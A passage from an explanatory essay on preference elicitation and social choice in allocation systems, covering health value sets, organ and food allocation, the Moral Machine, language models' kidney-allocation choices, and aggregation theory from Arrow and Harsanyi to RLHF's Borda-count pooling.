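| Other conditions, extends life | Just over a fifth | −9% |
| Other conditions, does not extend life | About a fifth | +59% |

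The last row includes medicines for migraine, ulcerative colitis and psoriasis. They look much less cost-effective because the new value set gives utilities that are higher on average and span a narrower range. Suppose a patient's utility without treatment is 0.6 under the old value set and 0.75 under the new one. A drug that costs £4,000 a year raises it to 0.8 under the old set and 0.875 under the new one. The gain falls from 0.2 to 0.125, so the cost per QALY rises from £20,000 to £32,000. Another drug costs £12,000 and gives a similar patient one more year of life without improving her health. That year now counts as 0.75 QALYs instead of 0.6, so the cost per QALY falls from £20,000 to £16,000.

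The people interviewed said how many years of life they would give up to avoid various health problems. The shift in priority between groups of patients followed from calculations using those answers, and nobody interviewed voted to make migraine treatment a lower priority. It is also unclear how much of the change reflects new preferences. OHE notes that mental health and usual activities now count for relatively more and mobility and self-care for less, but that the longer questionnaire and new interview methods may explain part of the difference.

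NICE acknowledges that the change could harm people with some chronic and disabling conditions, and says it will promote the flexibility its methods already allow. Lamb warns that patients could lose access to some medicines. His organization's members sell those medicines, but the organization's review of 71 appraisals found the same pattern as NICE's smaller review.

### Professionals and institutions

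Professionals' preferences have a claim to count because professionals see many patients, while most patients know only their own illness. An experienced nurse can compare the different ways patients live with heart failure. That experience is a reason to consult professionals but not to let them set the trade-offs, and the same is true of experts who claim moral knowledge. Professionals may also favour arrangements that suit their own work. In the lung exercise, their answers stayed closest to the existing weights, which might reflect good judgement about transplants or familiarity with the old score.

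The institution that pays for or runs the system has a different claim. It sees all the competing demands and has to meet them from one budget, so it can notice effects that no individual respondent would consider. NICE, for example, lets its committees multiply the QALYs from a treatment by 1.2 or 1.7 if the condition is severe enough, a weight that does not come from the value set. NICE justified this rule by appealing to public preferences, but OHE says its own research suggests the current version does not match those preferences well.

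Choices an institution makes for convenience can also be mistaken for its policy. 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, collects surplus food from shops and other donors and sends it to organizations that feed people. Its dispatchers chose where each donation went, and a single dispatcher sometimes handled more than 100 a day. They often chose a recipient that was convenient, and a fifth of the recipient organizations received 70 per cent of the donations.

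### A food charity asks its stakeholders

The charity wanted an algorithm that would spread food more fairly and reduce the dispatchers' workload. *WeBuildAI* describes how Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) spent a year designing one with three of its staff, eight people from recipient organizations, six donors and a group of volunteer drivers. The main conflict was between need and distance. Donors are often in wealthier areas, so sending food to the nearest organization saves driving but tends to favour places that need it less.

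The researchers first listed the attributes that people had mentioned most often in earlier interviews and for which reliable data existed, such as distance and the poverty rate. Each participant then built two versions of a personal model. For one, they chose between pairs of possible recipients, and a program fitted weights to their choices. For the other, they wrote their own rule by giving points to each attribute. After seeing what each version would decide, participants picked the one that better matched their beliefs. Whenever a donation arrives, each participant's model ranks the possible recipients, the system combines the rankings by vote, and a dispatcher sees the result with an explanation.

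When applied to past donations, the algorithm distributed food more equitably than the dispatchers had, without losing efficiency. Participants felt confident that their models represented them, and the process also exposed inconsistencies in how the dispatchers made decisions. Participants had much more control than people in the heart survey because they could inspect and reject a model. But only 15 of the 23 completed every session, so the most committed participants had more opportunity to refine their views than the others.

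The people who eat the food took no part, and staff of the recipient organizations spoke for them. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients generally know nothing about how donations reach them, and that the charity had no contact details for them, for privacy reasons. The privacy problem was real, though the organizations could perhaps have passed on an invitation. The lack of knowledge is a weaker reason, because researchers can quickly explain a delivery system, and the clients know best what it is like to go without food. All but one of the participants were white, and 14 of the 16 who answered a survey about their background had at least a bachelor's degree. Lee and colleagues planned to recruit more widely and to look for a way to include clients.

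Other critics object to the method itself. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) calls models of this kind "algorithmic proxies" for participation. A developer on one resource-allocation project reported that many participants ended the process with very different priorities from those they started with. Someone might begin by wanting only resources close to home. A model fitted on the first day would still reflect priorities that the participant had since abandoned.

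*What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* uses school assignment to argue that participation based on individual preferences may hold back social justice. A parent who ranks five schools can't use the ranking to say that the city should improve the worst one. Food pantry clients might likewise prefer money to surplus food, and no weight on distance or poverty would express that. This objection means that the people who chose what to ask had more influence than those who answered, but it doesn't make the Pittsburgh algorithm worse than the dispatchers' habits.

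### Whoever happened to answer

The Moral Machine is a website that shows visitors a self-driving car with failed brakes and asks whom it should kill. The possible victims differ in number, age, gender, health and species. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) uses 18,254,285 answers from 1,303,778 visitors to design a system that could make such choices. It fits a model to each visitor's answers and averages the models' weights. The car would choose the outcome with the highest utility under the averaged model, but only if no technical measure could avoid the accident and no legal rule settled the choice.

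The sample is enormous, and each visitor counts equally. Lee and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the Moral Machine system, defend relying on volunteers by noting that elections do too. But an election gives every eligible voter notice and a chance to vote, and voters know that the result will bind them. The Moral Machine's visitors were helping to show how people make ethical decisions. Noothigattu and colleagues realized afterwards that the same data could automate those decisions, so none of the visitors could have answered with that use in mind. Some might have been more careful if they had.

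A larger sample doesn't correct for who chose to visit the website. Suppose half a population would save the younger victim and half the older one, and the first half are three times as likely to visit. Then 75 per cent of the answers will favour the young, whether a thousand people respond or a million. A random sample of 1,200, the number in the British health interviews, would usually come within three percentage points of the true 50 per cent.

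Each visitor also gave only 14 answers on average. When Noothigattu and colleagues tested their method on invented voters, it identified the right winner 84 per cent of the time with 30 answers per voter and 92 per cent with 100. Averaging over a million people reduces random error, so having few answers per person matters less for the group than for any individual. Lee and colleagues make a more basic criticism, that opinions about hypothetical moral dilemmas are difficult to translate into working technology.

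Small convenience samples have the same problem without the advantage of size. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a project by Freedman and others that used the answers of 289 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to set weights for eight types of kidney patient. Answers from people who happen to respond can show that a method works, but they don't give an institution the authority to apply the result to anyone else.

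### Patients who cannot speak for themselves

When a patient is unconscious, the relevant preferences for treatment decisions are the patient's own. Doctors and relatives try to choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard known as substituted judgement. Benzinger and colleagues cite evidence that relatives often guess wrong and find the task distressing. Advance written instructions are often missing or too vague for the situation.

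Rid and Wendler proposed a "patient preference predictor" that would use data such as health records and surveys to estimate what a patient with given characteristics would want. Earp and others have discussed adding documents that reveal the individual's own reasons and values.

A predictor that relies on population data can misjudge patients whose preferences differ from the majority's. If 70 per cent of people like the patient would refuse a ventilator, a program that always predicts refusal will be right 70 per cent of the time but wrong about everyone who would have accepted. In the survey by Benzinger and colleagues, one doctor worried that statistical programs show only the peak of the distribution, and others defended a patient's right to make an irrational choice. Relatives make mistakes too, but a daughter may know that her father would have accepted the ventilator.

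Personal records could pick out some of the exceptions. But people write emails and social media posts for other purposes, often years before they fall ill. A man who once joked that he would rather die than live in a nursing home may not have meant it, or may have since changed his mind. Researchers can test a predictor on people who are still able to answer, by hiding their answers from it, but they can't check its prediction for a patient who never regains consciousness. The research on health states also calls into question healthy people's predictions about illness.

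Accuracy may not be the only thing that matters, either. Many people would want their wife or husband to decide even if a program guessed slightly better, because they trust that person to deal with whatever comes up. Letting a prediction override the spouse would violate that preference in an attempt to satisfy another. It is therefore sensible to use a predictor as evidence for the person who decides, unless the patient agreed in advance to give it more weight. The doctors in the survey were hesitant even about this advisory role, and viewed ethics consultations with other people more favorably.

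### Language models that nobody asked

A hospital that asks a language model which patient should receive a kidney will get an answer even if nobody chose the trade-offs behind it. Developers train these models on text and on people's ratings of responses, few of which concern kidneys. The resulting preferences are not those of patients, the public or doctors, and the developer may not know what they are.

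*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with people in earlier studies. In one experiment, each choice was between two patients who differed in age, drinking habits or number of dependents. Nine of the 14 pairs differed in only one of these, and five required a trade-off. The researchers ran the whole series 60 times on each model. Like most people, the models generally favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers, but they diverged on dependents. Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients with fewer dependents, the opposite of what most people chose. GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models favoured patients with more dependents only when nothing else differed.

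People also disagreed with one another far more than the models' answers varied. About 17 per cent of the human answers went to the less popular patient, compared with between 0.2 and 6.2 per cent for eight of the models. The comparison is slightly unfair because the human figure reflects differences between people, and one person who answered the same questions 60 times would also be fairly consistent. But the gap matters if one model advises many hospitals. If one doctor passed over a patient, another might disagree, but the same model would probably pass over that patient at every hospital. The models also rarely chose to flip a coin when the researchers offered that option.

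The models in the study date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may weigh dependents differently. Extra training on a small number of human decisions often brought the models' choices closer to people's and made the models express indecision more often, though still not in the same way people do. This is a promising way to reduce the mismatch, but someone still has to choose whose decisions to train on.

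### Filtering out prejudice and self-interest

Every one of these sources can supply preferences that seem unfit to count. Some people may rate life with a disability low out of contempt, and volunteers may want food to go wherever the drive is shortest. The argument for removing such preferences runs as follows:

1. Some preferences express prejudice, or only the respondent's own interest.
2. Preferences of that kind give an institution no reason to treat anyone worse.
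3. Someone can identify and remove them without doing greater harm.
4. So institutions should remove them before they use the function.

The argument is much stronger for prejudice than for self-interest. If a respondent would deny a patient a kidney out of racial hatred, that hatred is no reason to withhold it. But a patient's interest in surviving is part of what an allocation system exists to serve. Even the volunteers' dislike of long drives is useful information, because a charity whose drivers quit can't make deliveries. Self-interest is a problem mainly when one group is overrepresented among the respondents, and balancing the sample is a better remedy than deleting answers.

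Some researchers hope that no filter is necessary. Conitzer and others, whom Noothigattu and colleagues quote, suggest that individual moral mistakes may be "washed out in the aggregate". Averaging can cancel mistakes that point in different directions, but it does not remove a prejudice that most respondents share.

Identifying prejudice is the hardest step. A respondent may give a severe disability a utility of 0.2 because they despise disabled people, fear the condition or know nothing about it, and the number doesn't show which. Better information would help with ignorance and perhaps with fear. An analyst who deleted low values as prejudiced would also delete those from people who had lived with the condition and found it terrible.

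Judging preferences by who holds them is no more reliable. Some patient groups in the United States say that QALYs discriminate against disabled and severely ill people, and the law bars certain federal programmes from using them. *Public deliberation on health gain measures* reports that many of these groups receive money from the drug industry, which has lobbied against QALYs. That funding is a reason to check the groups' claims carefully, but it doesn't make them false, since the arithmetic in the paralysis example is the same whoever pays for it.

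Institutions can avoid guessing at respondents' motives by excluding attributes from a survey instead of excluding people. If a survey never mentions the gender of the possible victims, nobody's view of gender can affect the weights directly. The Moral Machine did mention gender, so the designers of a system that used all of its data would have to decide whether a woman's life should count for more than a man's. Leaving an attribute out treats every respondent alike, and critics can see which attributes were omitted.

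Someone still has to draw up the list, and their authority to do so depends on the attribute. Where discrimination law forbids officials to consider race, an analyst who leaves race out is applying a rule that a legislature made. But some people in the kidney interviews counted heavy drinking against a patient, while others would call that a prejudice against sick people, so an analyst who removes drinking from the list is taking a side in a moral dispute.

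Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, argue that such decisions should themselves be democratic. They suggest that a deliberative council, advised by experts, could set each group's weight, and they treat whether to build a system at all as the first collective decision. Someone must choose the council, though, and its members may share the prejudices they are supposed to remove. Elected legislatures have the same weakness, but voters can replace them and courts in many countries can overturn discriminatory laws, while an analyst working alone faces neither check. Where no law settles the matter, the analyst should therefore publish the weights with and without the disputed attribute, and leave the choice to a body that the people affected can challenge.

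## Combining many people's preferences into one function

After an institution has decided whose preferences count and fitted a utility function to each person's answers, it has to combine these functions into one. Different methods of combining them can rank the same patients in opposite orders.

Suppose three respondents, Ines, Karl and Ruth, judge two patients on medical urgency and survival benefit, meaning how much longer the patient would live with a transplant. Patient A scores 0.9 on urgency and 0.3 on benefit, and patient B scores 0.4 and 0.7. Ines and Karl each give urgency a weight of 0.4 and benefit a weight of 0.6, while Ruth gives urgency 0.8 and benefit 0.2.

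| | Weight on urgency | Utility of patient A | Utility of patient B | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 0.4 | 0.54 | 0.58 | B |
| Karl | 0.4 | 0.54 | 0.58 | B |
| Ruth | 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.46 | A |
| Average | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.54 | A |

Averaging the weights, as the heart study did, puts A first. A majority vote puts B first by two to one. A third method rescales each person's utilities so that their favourite patient gets 1 and their least favourite gets 0, then adds them up. It also puts B first, by 2 points to 1.

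The methods give different results because they treat strength of preference differently. Ines and Karl each prefer B by only 0.04, while Ruth prefers A by 0.32. Averaging lets Ruth's large gap outweigh the two small ones, voting ignores the size of the gaps, and rescaling makes all three gaps equal.

Rescaling also means that adding a patient whom everyone ranks last can reverse the order of the others. If a third patient, C, scores 0.1 on both attributes, all three people rank C last with a utility of 0.1. Each person's scale then runs from 0.1 to the utility of their favourite, and the totals become 2.83 for A and 2.53 for B. B was ahead before C was added, and nobody has changed their mind about A or B.

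### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method based on rankings alone can avoid every problem of this kind. He considered rules that take each person's ranking of three or more options and produce a ranking for the group. Csaszar and Eklund (2026), in *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption*, list the four conditions he wanted such a rule to meet:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule produces a group ranking whatever rankings people submit.
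- **Weak Pareto principle:** if everyone prefers X to Y, the group ranks X above Y.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the group's order of X and Y depends only on how people rank those two.
- **Non-dictatorship:** no single person's preferences always prevail.

Arrow showed that no rule meets all four. Majority voting fails because its results can form a cycle. Suppose the attributes are urgency, benefit and being hard to match, and each of three patients scores 1 on a different attribute and 0 on the others. Ines weights the attributes 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, Karl 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and Ruth 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. By two votes to one, the urgent patient beats the one who would benefit most, who beats the hard-to-match patient, who beats the urgent one, so the vote gives no ranking.

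With only two attributes, majority preferences cannot form a cycle. As the weight on urgency rises, a person's preference between two patients can switch only once, so the majority always agrees with the person whose weight is the median. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply because it assumes that people may hold any ranking, and weighted sums of two attributes rule some rankings out. Real allocation scores have more attributes, so this guarantee doesn't hold for them.

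Arrow's theorem rules out an ideal rule for combining preferences, and some writers conclude that a group cannot have a utility function. Csaszar and Eklund disagree, because real organizations use imperfect rules and an analyst can still work out the preferences those rules imply. An institution that has fitted a utility function to each person can also avoid the theorem by adding the utilities, since the functions record how much each person prefers one option to another as well as the order. Adding them requires that these differences in utility be comparable between people.

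### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi published the best-known argument for adding utilities. It concerns choices between lotteries, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the theorem with three conditions:

1. Each person's preferences between lotteries obey the axioms of expected utility theory. This means that outcomes can have numbers such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher average.
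2. The group's preferences obey the same axioms.
3. If everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does the group. If somebody also finds it better, the group finds it better.

If all three hold, the group's utility W must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities:

W = a1·u1 + a2·u2 + ... + an·un

Every a is a positive number. A group that accepts the conditions therefore has to add utilities in some proportion, so it cannot decide by majority vote or by looking only at the worst-off person. But the theorem does not specify the proportions. Counting Ruth's utility ten times as much as Ines's would satisfy it just as well as counting them equally.

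Critics have challenged the second and third of these conditions, though all of them look mild. Suppose a heart would do equal good in either of two patients. Under the second condition, tossing a coin is no better than giving the heart to the first patient. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the toss can be better, because it gives both patients a fair chance. Anyone who agrees with Diamond has a reason to reject the second condition for allocating scarce organs.

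The third condition can fail when people agree for incompatible reasons. Half a committee might support a new rule because they expect it to help children at adults' expense, and the other half because they expect it to help adults at children's expense. The committee would be unanimous even though at least half its members were wrong about the rule's effects. Greaves cites Mongin and d'Aspremont's view that people have the final say over their own tastes, but that their factual beliefs don't deserve the same deference.

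Harsanyi's theorem supports adding the numbers fitted to survey answers only if those numbers also predict choices between lotteries. The heart survey asked people to compare systems with definite results, so their answers do not show how they feel about gambles. A respondent might value every extra year of life equally and still prefer a certain 12 years to an even chance of 5 or 20.

### Comparing one person's utilities with another's

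A person's choices do not determine the scale of their utility function. If Ruth's utilities were all a fifth as large, she would make exactly the same choices. But the totals for the two patients would change from 1.86 for A and 1.62 for B to 1.24 for A and 1.25 for B, so B would come first. Adding utilities therefore requires an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that Ruth's gain from one result is larger or smaller than Ines's gain from another. This judgement cannot be derived from either woman's answers about her own preferences.

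In the worked example, each respondent's weights add up to 1. This assumes that a change from the worst level of everything to the best matters equally to every respondent. Health economists make a similar assumption when they set the value of full health at 1 and of being dead at 0 for everybody. Such conventions are reasonable, partly because nobody can gain influence by claiming to feel more strongly. But they also mean that a person who cares intensely about who gets a heart counts no more than one who hardly cares.

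Other scaling conventions give different results. In an appendix, Zilberstein and colleagues describe scaling each person's weights so that their squares add up to 1, and they acknowledge that the average depends on using a common scale. With six goals, this method favours people with broad concerns, because the weights of a respondent who cares equally about all six are 0.41 each and total 2.45, while the weights of one who cares about a single goal total 1. In the two-attribute example, the average share of weight on urgency falls only from 0.53 to 0.52.

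Even when a group must treat its members equally, somebody has to decide how large one unit of Ruth's utility is compared with one of Ines's. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) states a version of Harsanyi's theorem in which the group must treat users symmetrically, and the result is a plain sum of their utilities. Symmetry rules out counting Ruth ten times, but equal treatment has no definite meaning until somebody has decided how her units compare with Ines's.

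### Sen's objection

Harsanyi took the theorem as a defence of utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. The economist Amartya Sen objected that the utilities in the theorem may not measure well-being. Suppose Anna thinks that four more years of life for certain are as good as a coin toss between ten years and immediate death. If ten years have a utility of 1 and death has 0, four years must have 0.5. But perhaps four years do her only 40 per cent as much good as ten, and she rates them as highly as the coin toss because she dislikes risk. Adding her utility to other people's would then count her caution as well-being.

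On the utility scale, the first four years are worth as much as the next six. On the other scale, the next six are worth 1.5 times as much as the first four. A health service choosing between saving Anna for four years and extending someone else's life from four years to ten could therefore choose differently depending on which scale it used.

Harsanyi replied that Sen accepted the sum and refused only to call it welfare, a refusal he described as a "camouflage operation". Greaves thinks Harsanyi missed Sen's point, but understandably, because before decision theory nobody had specified what would make one gain in well-being exactly twice as large as another. On this account, "well-being" did not pick out a single scale, so Harsanyi was entitled to choose one based on attitudes to risk, and the dispute is largely about words.

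This is a persuasive defence of Harsanyi's right to call the result utilitarian, but it helps an institution much less. If no fact determines which scale is correct, whoever adopts one is making a choice, and that choice can decide who lives longer, as in Anna's case. Greaves also accepts a separate criticism, that without interpersonal comparisons Harsanyi established only a weighted sum.

Economists have continued to argue about the theorem. Weymark had turned Sen's criticism into a formal argument, but in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005) he conceded that one reply identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) answered Sen by adding assumptions to the theorem so that its conclusion could be interpreted as utilitarian. This answer can persuade only people who accept the extra assumptions.

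### What happens when analysts pool the answers

The heart researchers fitted a function for each person and then averaged the functions. Developers of language models usually put everyone's comparisons into one dataset and fit a single logistic model, as if all the answers came from one person with inconsistent preferences. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this procedure amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count.

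An option's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the other options. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that the fitted function ranks one option above another exactly when the first has the higher Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn at random and a function flexible enough to give each option any score. Actual training only approximates these conditions. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that developers have few comparisons and must use a reward model that generalizes across prompts.

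Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose that 80 per cent of users have high incomes and give a utility of 0.5 to an answer that mentions the grant and 0.6 to one that doesn't. The other 20 per cent give the same answers utilities of 1 and 0.1. The answer that mentions the grant has the higher average utility, 0.6 against 0.5. But if everyone picks the answer they prefer, it wins only 20 per cent of the comparisons, and the company trains the chatbot to leave the grant out. Each comparison records only which answer a person preferred, so the strength of the minority's preference is lost.

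The Borda count also does not always follow the majority. Suppose 60 per cent of people rank three answers X, Y, Z, and the rest rank them Y, Z, X. X gets 60 per cent of the vote against each rival, so its count is 60 per cent. Y gets 40 per cent against X and 100 per cent against Z, so its count is the average, 70 per cent, and the fitted function puts it first. If the developers had left out Z, X would have come first. Adding or removing one answer can therefore change which of the others wins.

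Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooling does recover the order of average utilities when disagreement follows the same pattern for every option and is independent between options. The grant example breaks this condition because people disagree far more about one answer than about the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover this order from comparisons like these.

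Reducing the influence of extreme preferences is sometimes desirable. The low-income students have a good claim to more weight, but a few fanatics who would get enormous utility from an answer that insults their enemies do not. The Borda count reduces the influence of both groups, and the comparisons don't show whether a strong preference comes from need or obsession.

### How much average utility can be lost

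People's inconsistency reduces this problem because it gives some information about how strong their preferences are. Ines and Karl are nearly indifferent between the two patients, so each will sometimes choose A and sometimes the other, while Ruth will almost always choose A. If each person follows the logistic model with their utilities multiplied by 10, Ines and Karl choose A about 40 per cent of the time and Ruth 96 per cent of the time. A then wins 59 per cent of the pooled comparisons, which agrees with the average and not with the majority vote.

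In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated how close a method using this information can come to the best achievable average utility. They define distortion as the worst-case ratio of that best average to the average utility the method delivers. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and a number β describes how sharply people's choices respond to differences in utility. When β is 5, a person choosing between two options picks the better one about 62 per cent of the time if its utility is 0.1 higher, and more than 99 per cent of the time if its utility is 1 higher.

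If each user makes one comparison and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

This is about 2.5 when β is 5, and about 5 when β is 10. The proof uses a small group of users with a strong preference. When β is 5, suppose a fifth of users get a utility of 1 from one particular answer and 0 from the rest. The other users get 0 from that answer and 0.1 from each of the rest. That answer has an average utility of 0.20, while the other answers average 0.08. But it wins almost exactly half its comparisons, so the pooled data look random and no method can use them to identify it as the best answer.

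The standard method can do worse than this minimum. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is at most the square of the expression above, or about 6.4 when β is 5, if training can move the model freely towards the highest-scoring answer. In practice, developers keep the model close to its starting version, and the distortion can then grow exponentially with β. The reward model fits frequently compared pairs better than rarely compared ones, which matters if the starting version forces a choice between two answers that people seldom saw together. If developers do not draw the two answers in each pair independently, the distortion has no upper limit.

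An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback always achieves the minimum. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture would beat in head-to-head comparisons. These are worst-case results, and a real population might lose far less under either method. Developers who know little about how their users disagree therefore have a reason to prefer Nash learning, but the results do not show that today's chatbots give people two-fifths of the satisfaction they could provide.

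Asking each person more questions helps more directly. LM Arena, a website that ranks language models by users' votes, had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, an average of fewer than three each. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) therefore studies a design in which the same user compares the same pair several times on the same task. Someone who picks the same answer nine times out of ten probably has a stronger preference than someone who picks it five or six times. The heart survey asked each person 40 questions for a similar reason, which meant a much smaller sample.

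### Strategic answers

All these methods depend on people answering honestly. In the opening example, averaging gives the organ to patient A, whom Ines ranks second. If she claims to give urgency no weight, its average weight falls from 0.53 to 0.40 and B comes first. Ruth can respond by claiming a weight of 1, which raises the average to 0.47 and puts A first again. The final score would then be based on answers chosen to influence the result instead of people's real preferences.

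*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls a method strategyproof if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows that such methods are rare among rules that choose one winner from people's rankings. According to Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, every rule of this kind has at least one of three features: one voter can always choose the winner, only two outcomes are possible, or somebody can sometimes gain by submitting an insincere ballot.

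The theorem proves that opportunities for manipulation exist, but people may not notice or use them. One dishonest rater among thousands has little effect on a reward model, and finding a lie that helps may require knowing how everyone else will answer. Organized groups are a more serious concern because their members can coordinate. Under the Borda count, they could repeatedly mark the main rival to their favourite answer as worse than an obviously bad answer.

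Anagnostides and colleagues apply the theorem to organ allocation. They argue that small rural transplant centres gain when organs travel further, while urban centres gain when organs stay close to the donor. Staff at the two kinds of centre would therefore tend to give opposing answers when surveyed about how much distance should count. Centres might also campaign for one-year or five-year survival as an attribute, depending on which makes their results look better. These incentives are plausible, but Anagnostides and colleagues do not measure whether they affected anyone's answers.

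Anagnostides and colleagues' most concrete example comes from a survey on a new score for donor hearts, which gave 13.9 per cent of the weight to prior living donors, people who once gave an organ such as a kidney. They suggest this weight should apparently be zero for a fixed group of patients, and they mention the figure while discussing patients and families who inflate attributes that would help them. They also offer the innocent explanation that priority for past donors could encourage people to donate, which would save other patients.

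The survey's own figures favour the innocent explanation. OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Hearts Update, Summer 2024* (2024) reports the answers of 702 participants by group:

| Group | Participants | Medical urgency | Prior living donor | Very nearby candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients and caregivers | 138 | 37.5% | 13.8% | 3.6% |
| General public | 66 | 36.5% | 14.9% | 3.0% |
| Hospital professionals | 396 | 37.2% | 13.8% | 2.9% |
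| Organ procurement staff | 90 | 37.9% | 14.2% | 2.8% |
| Laboratory professionals | 12 | 37.8% | 13.7% | 3.6% |

Patients and professionals both gave the attribute a weight of 13.8 per cent, which suggests that patients didn't inflate it for their own benefit. Few heart patients can have donated an organ in the past, so most would gain nothing from exaggerating it. The heart committee had expected a lower weight and attributed the result to the many patients and caregivers who took part, reasoning that they would want to encourage donation. But patients and caregivers made up only a fifth of the participants and gave the attribute no more weight than hospital staff did, so the table doesn't support that explanation. Gratitude towards donors, which all the groups may share, fits the figures better.

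The same table cannot be used to test the claim about rural and urban centres, because it puts all hospital professionals in one row. If the two kinds of centre had opposite preferences, their answers could have cancelled out.

### Other rules and what they cost

An institution that distrusts the simple average has several alternatives. Applied to Ines, Karl and Ruth, they give these results:

| Rule | Patient A | Patient B | First |
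|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all three people | 0.62 | 0.54 | A |
| Ines and Karl as one group, Ruth as another | 0.66 | 0.52 | A |
| Median weight on urgency | 0.54 | 0.58 | B |
| Utility of the least satisfied person | 0.54 | 0.46 | A |
| Product of the three utilities | 0.23 | 0.15 | A |
| Average minus one standard deviation | 0.51 | 0.48 | A |
| Average minus two standard deviations | 0.39 | 0.43 | B |

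Weighting groups equally protects groups with few respondents from being outweighed by groups with many, but it gives individuals unequal influence, as in the lung exercise. In the heart survey, the official overall weights match the plain average of the five groups, so each of the 12 laboratory professionals counted 33 times as much as a hospital professional. This made almost no difference to the result because the groups agreed. Prior living donors get 14.1 per cent this way and about 13.9 per cent if every participant counts equally. Where groups disagree, the result depends on who defines them. For example, splitting hospital professionals into surgeons, physicians and nurses would raise their combined share from one-fifth to three-sevenths.

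**The median** protects against exaggeration. With two attributes, Ines cannot change the median weight to her advantage by claiming 0 instead of 0.4, and Ruth gains nothing by claiming 1. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes that people might rank the outcomes in any order, whereas here each person wants a weight as close as possible to their own. However, the median puts minorities with strong views at a disadvantage, since the result is the same whether Ruth's weight is 0.5 or 1. With more attributes, the medians may also not add up to 1. In the earlier three-attribute example, the median weight on each attribute is 0.3, so somebody must decide how to distribute the remaining 0.1. That adjustment can again give people a reason to misreport their weights.

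**Favouring the worst-off** addresses a familiar complaint about adding utilities. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) points out that a sum treats a world where half the people have a welfare of 1 and the other half 0 as equal to one where everybody has 0.5. Using only the lowest utility, or multiplying the utilities together, ranks the second world higher. Under either rule, one person with a utility of 0 reduces the whole result to 0, so people can easily sway the result by exaggerating. If Ines claims to put no weight on urgency, her apparent utility for patient A falls to 0.3 and the lowest-utility rule switches to B.

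A rule that protects the least satisfied survey respondent may not protect the sickest patient. If healthy members of the public supply the utilities, the person who most dislikes the result may be in no danger. An institution that wants to help the worst-off patients should give more weight to urgency instead of changing how it combines respondents' utilities.

Some committees favour their least satisfied members without using any formula. Csaszar and Eklund calculate that when a group approves a project only if every member agrees, its decisions imply a utility function close to the lowest of the members' utilities. When any one member can approve a project, the implied function is close to the highest. If two members would each independently approve half of all projects, they approve a quarter under the unanimity rule and three-quarters when one approval is enough. Weights fitted to a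 committee's past decisions will therefore reflect its voting procedure as well as its members' preferences.

Subtracting a penalty for disagreement is a milder way to limit inequality. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) defines a version that subtracts a chosen multiple of the standard deviation from the average utility. In the table, raising the multiple from one to two changes the winner from A to B. The penalty can also raise an option's score because somebody has come to like it less, which is hard to defend. If Ruth's utility for patient A fell from 0.78 to 0.60, while nobody else's changed, A's score with a multiple of two would rise from 0.39 to 0.50.

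### Compromise rules in loans and health care

Bargaining theory offers rules for parties with opposed interests. The Nash bargaining solution maximizes the product of everyone's gains over what they would have without an agreement. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is designed to give each party the same share of the most it could gain. Both reduce the need to compare one party's units of utility with another's, but they depend on a fallback position that someone has to specify.

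*Beyond Predictions* (Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei, 2025) describes a framework that tries several such rules and picks one. Each stakeholder has a reward function that scores every combination of action and outcome from 0 to 1. A predictive model estimates how likely each outcome is, and the framework calculates each stakeholder's expected reward from each action. It then applies five compromise rules, including the two bargaining solutions and a rule that favours the least satisfied party. Users weight the measures they care about, such as accuracy, profit and fairness. The framework uses the rule with the highest weighted total on past cases to recommend actions for new ones.

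In the first experiment, Vineis and colleagues used records from the American company Lending Club. The system could grant a loan, grant a smaller one or refuse, and the borrower might repay all, part or none of it. The stakeholders were a bank, an applicant and a regulator. Strategies that aimed only at prediction or at one stakeholder's interests tended to be accurate, but they treated demographic groups less equally and made less varied decisions. Making the bank and the applicant more self-interested sharpened the conflict between performance and fairness. Better predictive models and more data raised accuracy and profit without clearly changing how the compromise rules compared with the other strategies. This supports separating forecasts from values, since better forecasts did not settle the conflict between the parties.

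The second experiment used data on home visits for infants, with a health care provider, a policymaker and a parent as stakeholders. The system selected the families to visit, and the researchers compared the effects on children's cognitive test scores across groups.

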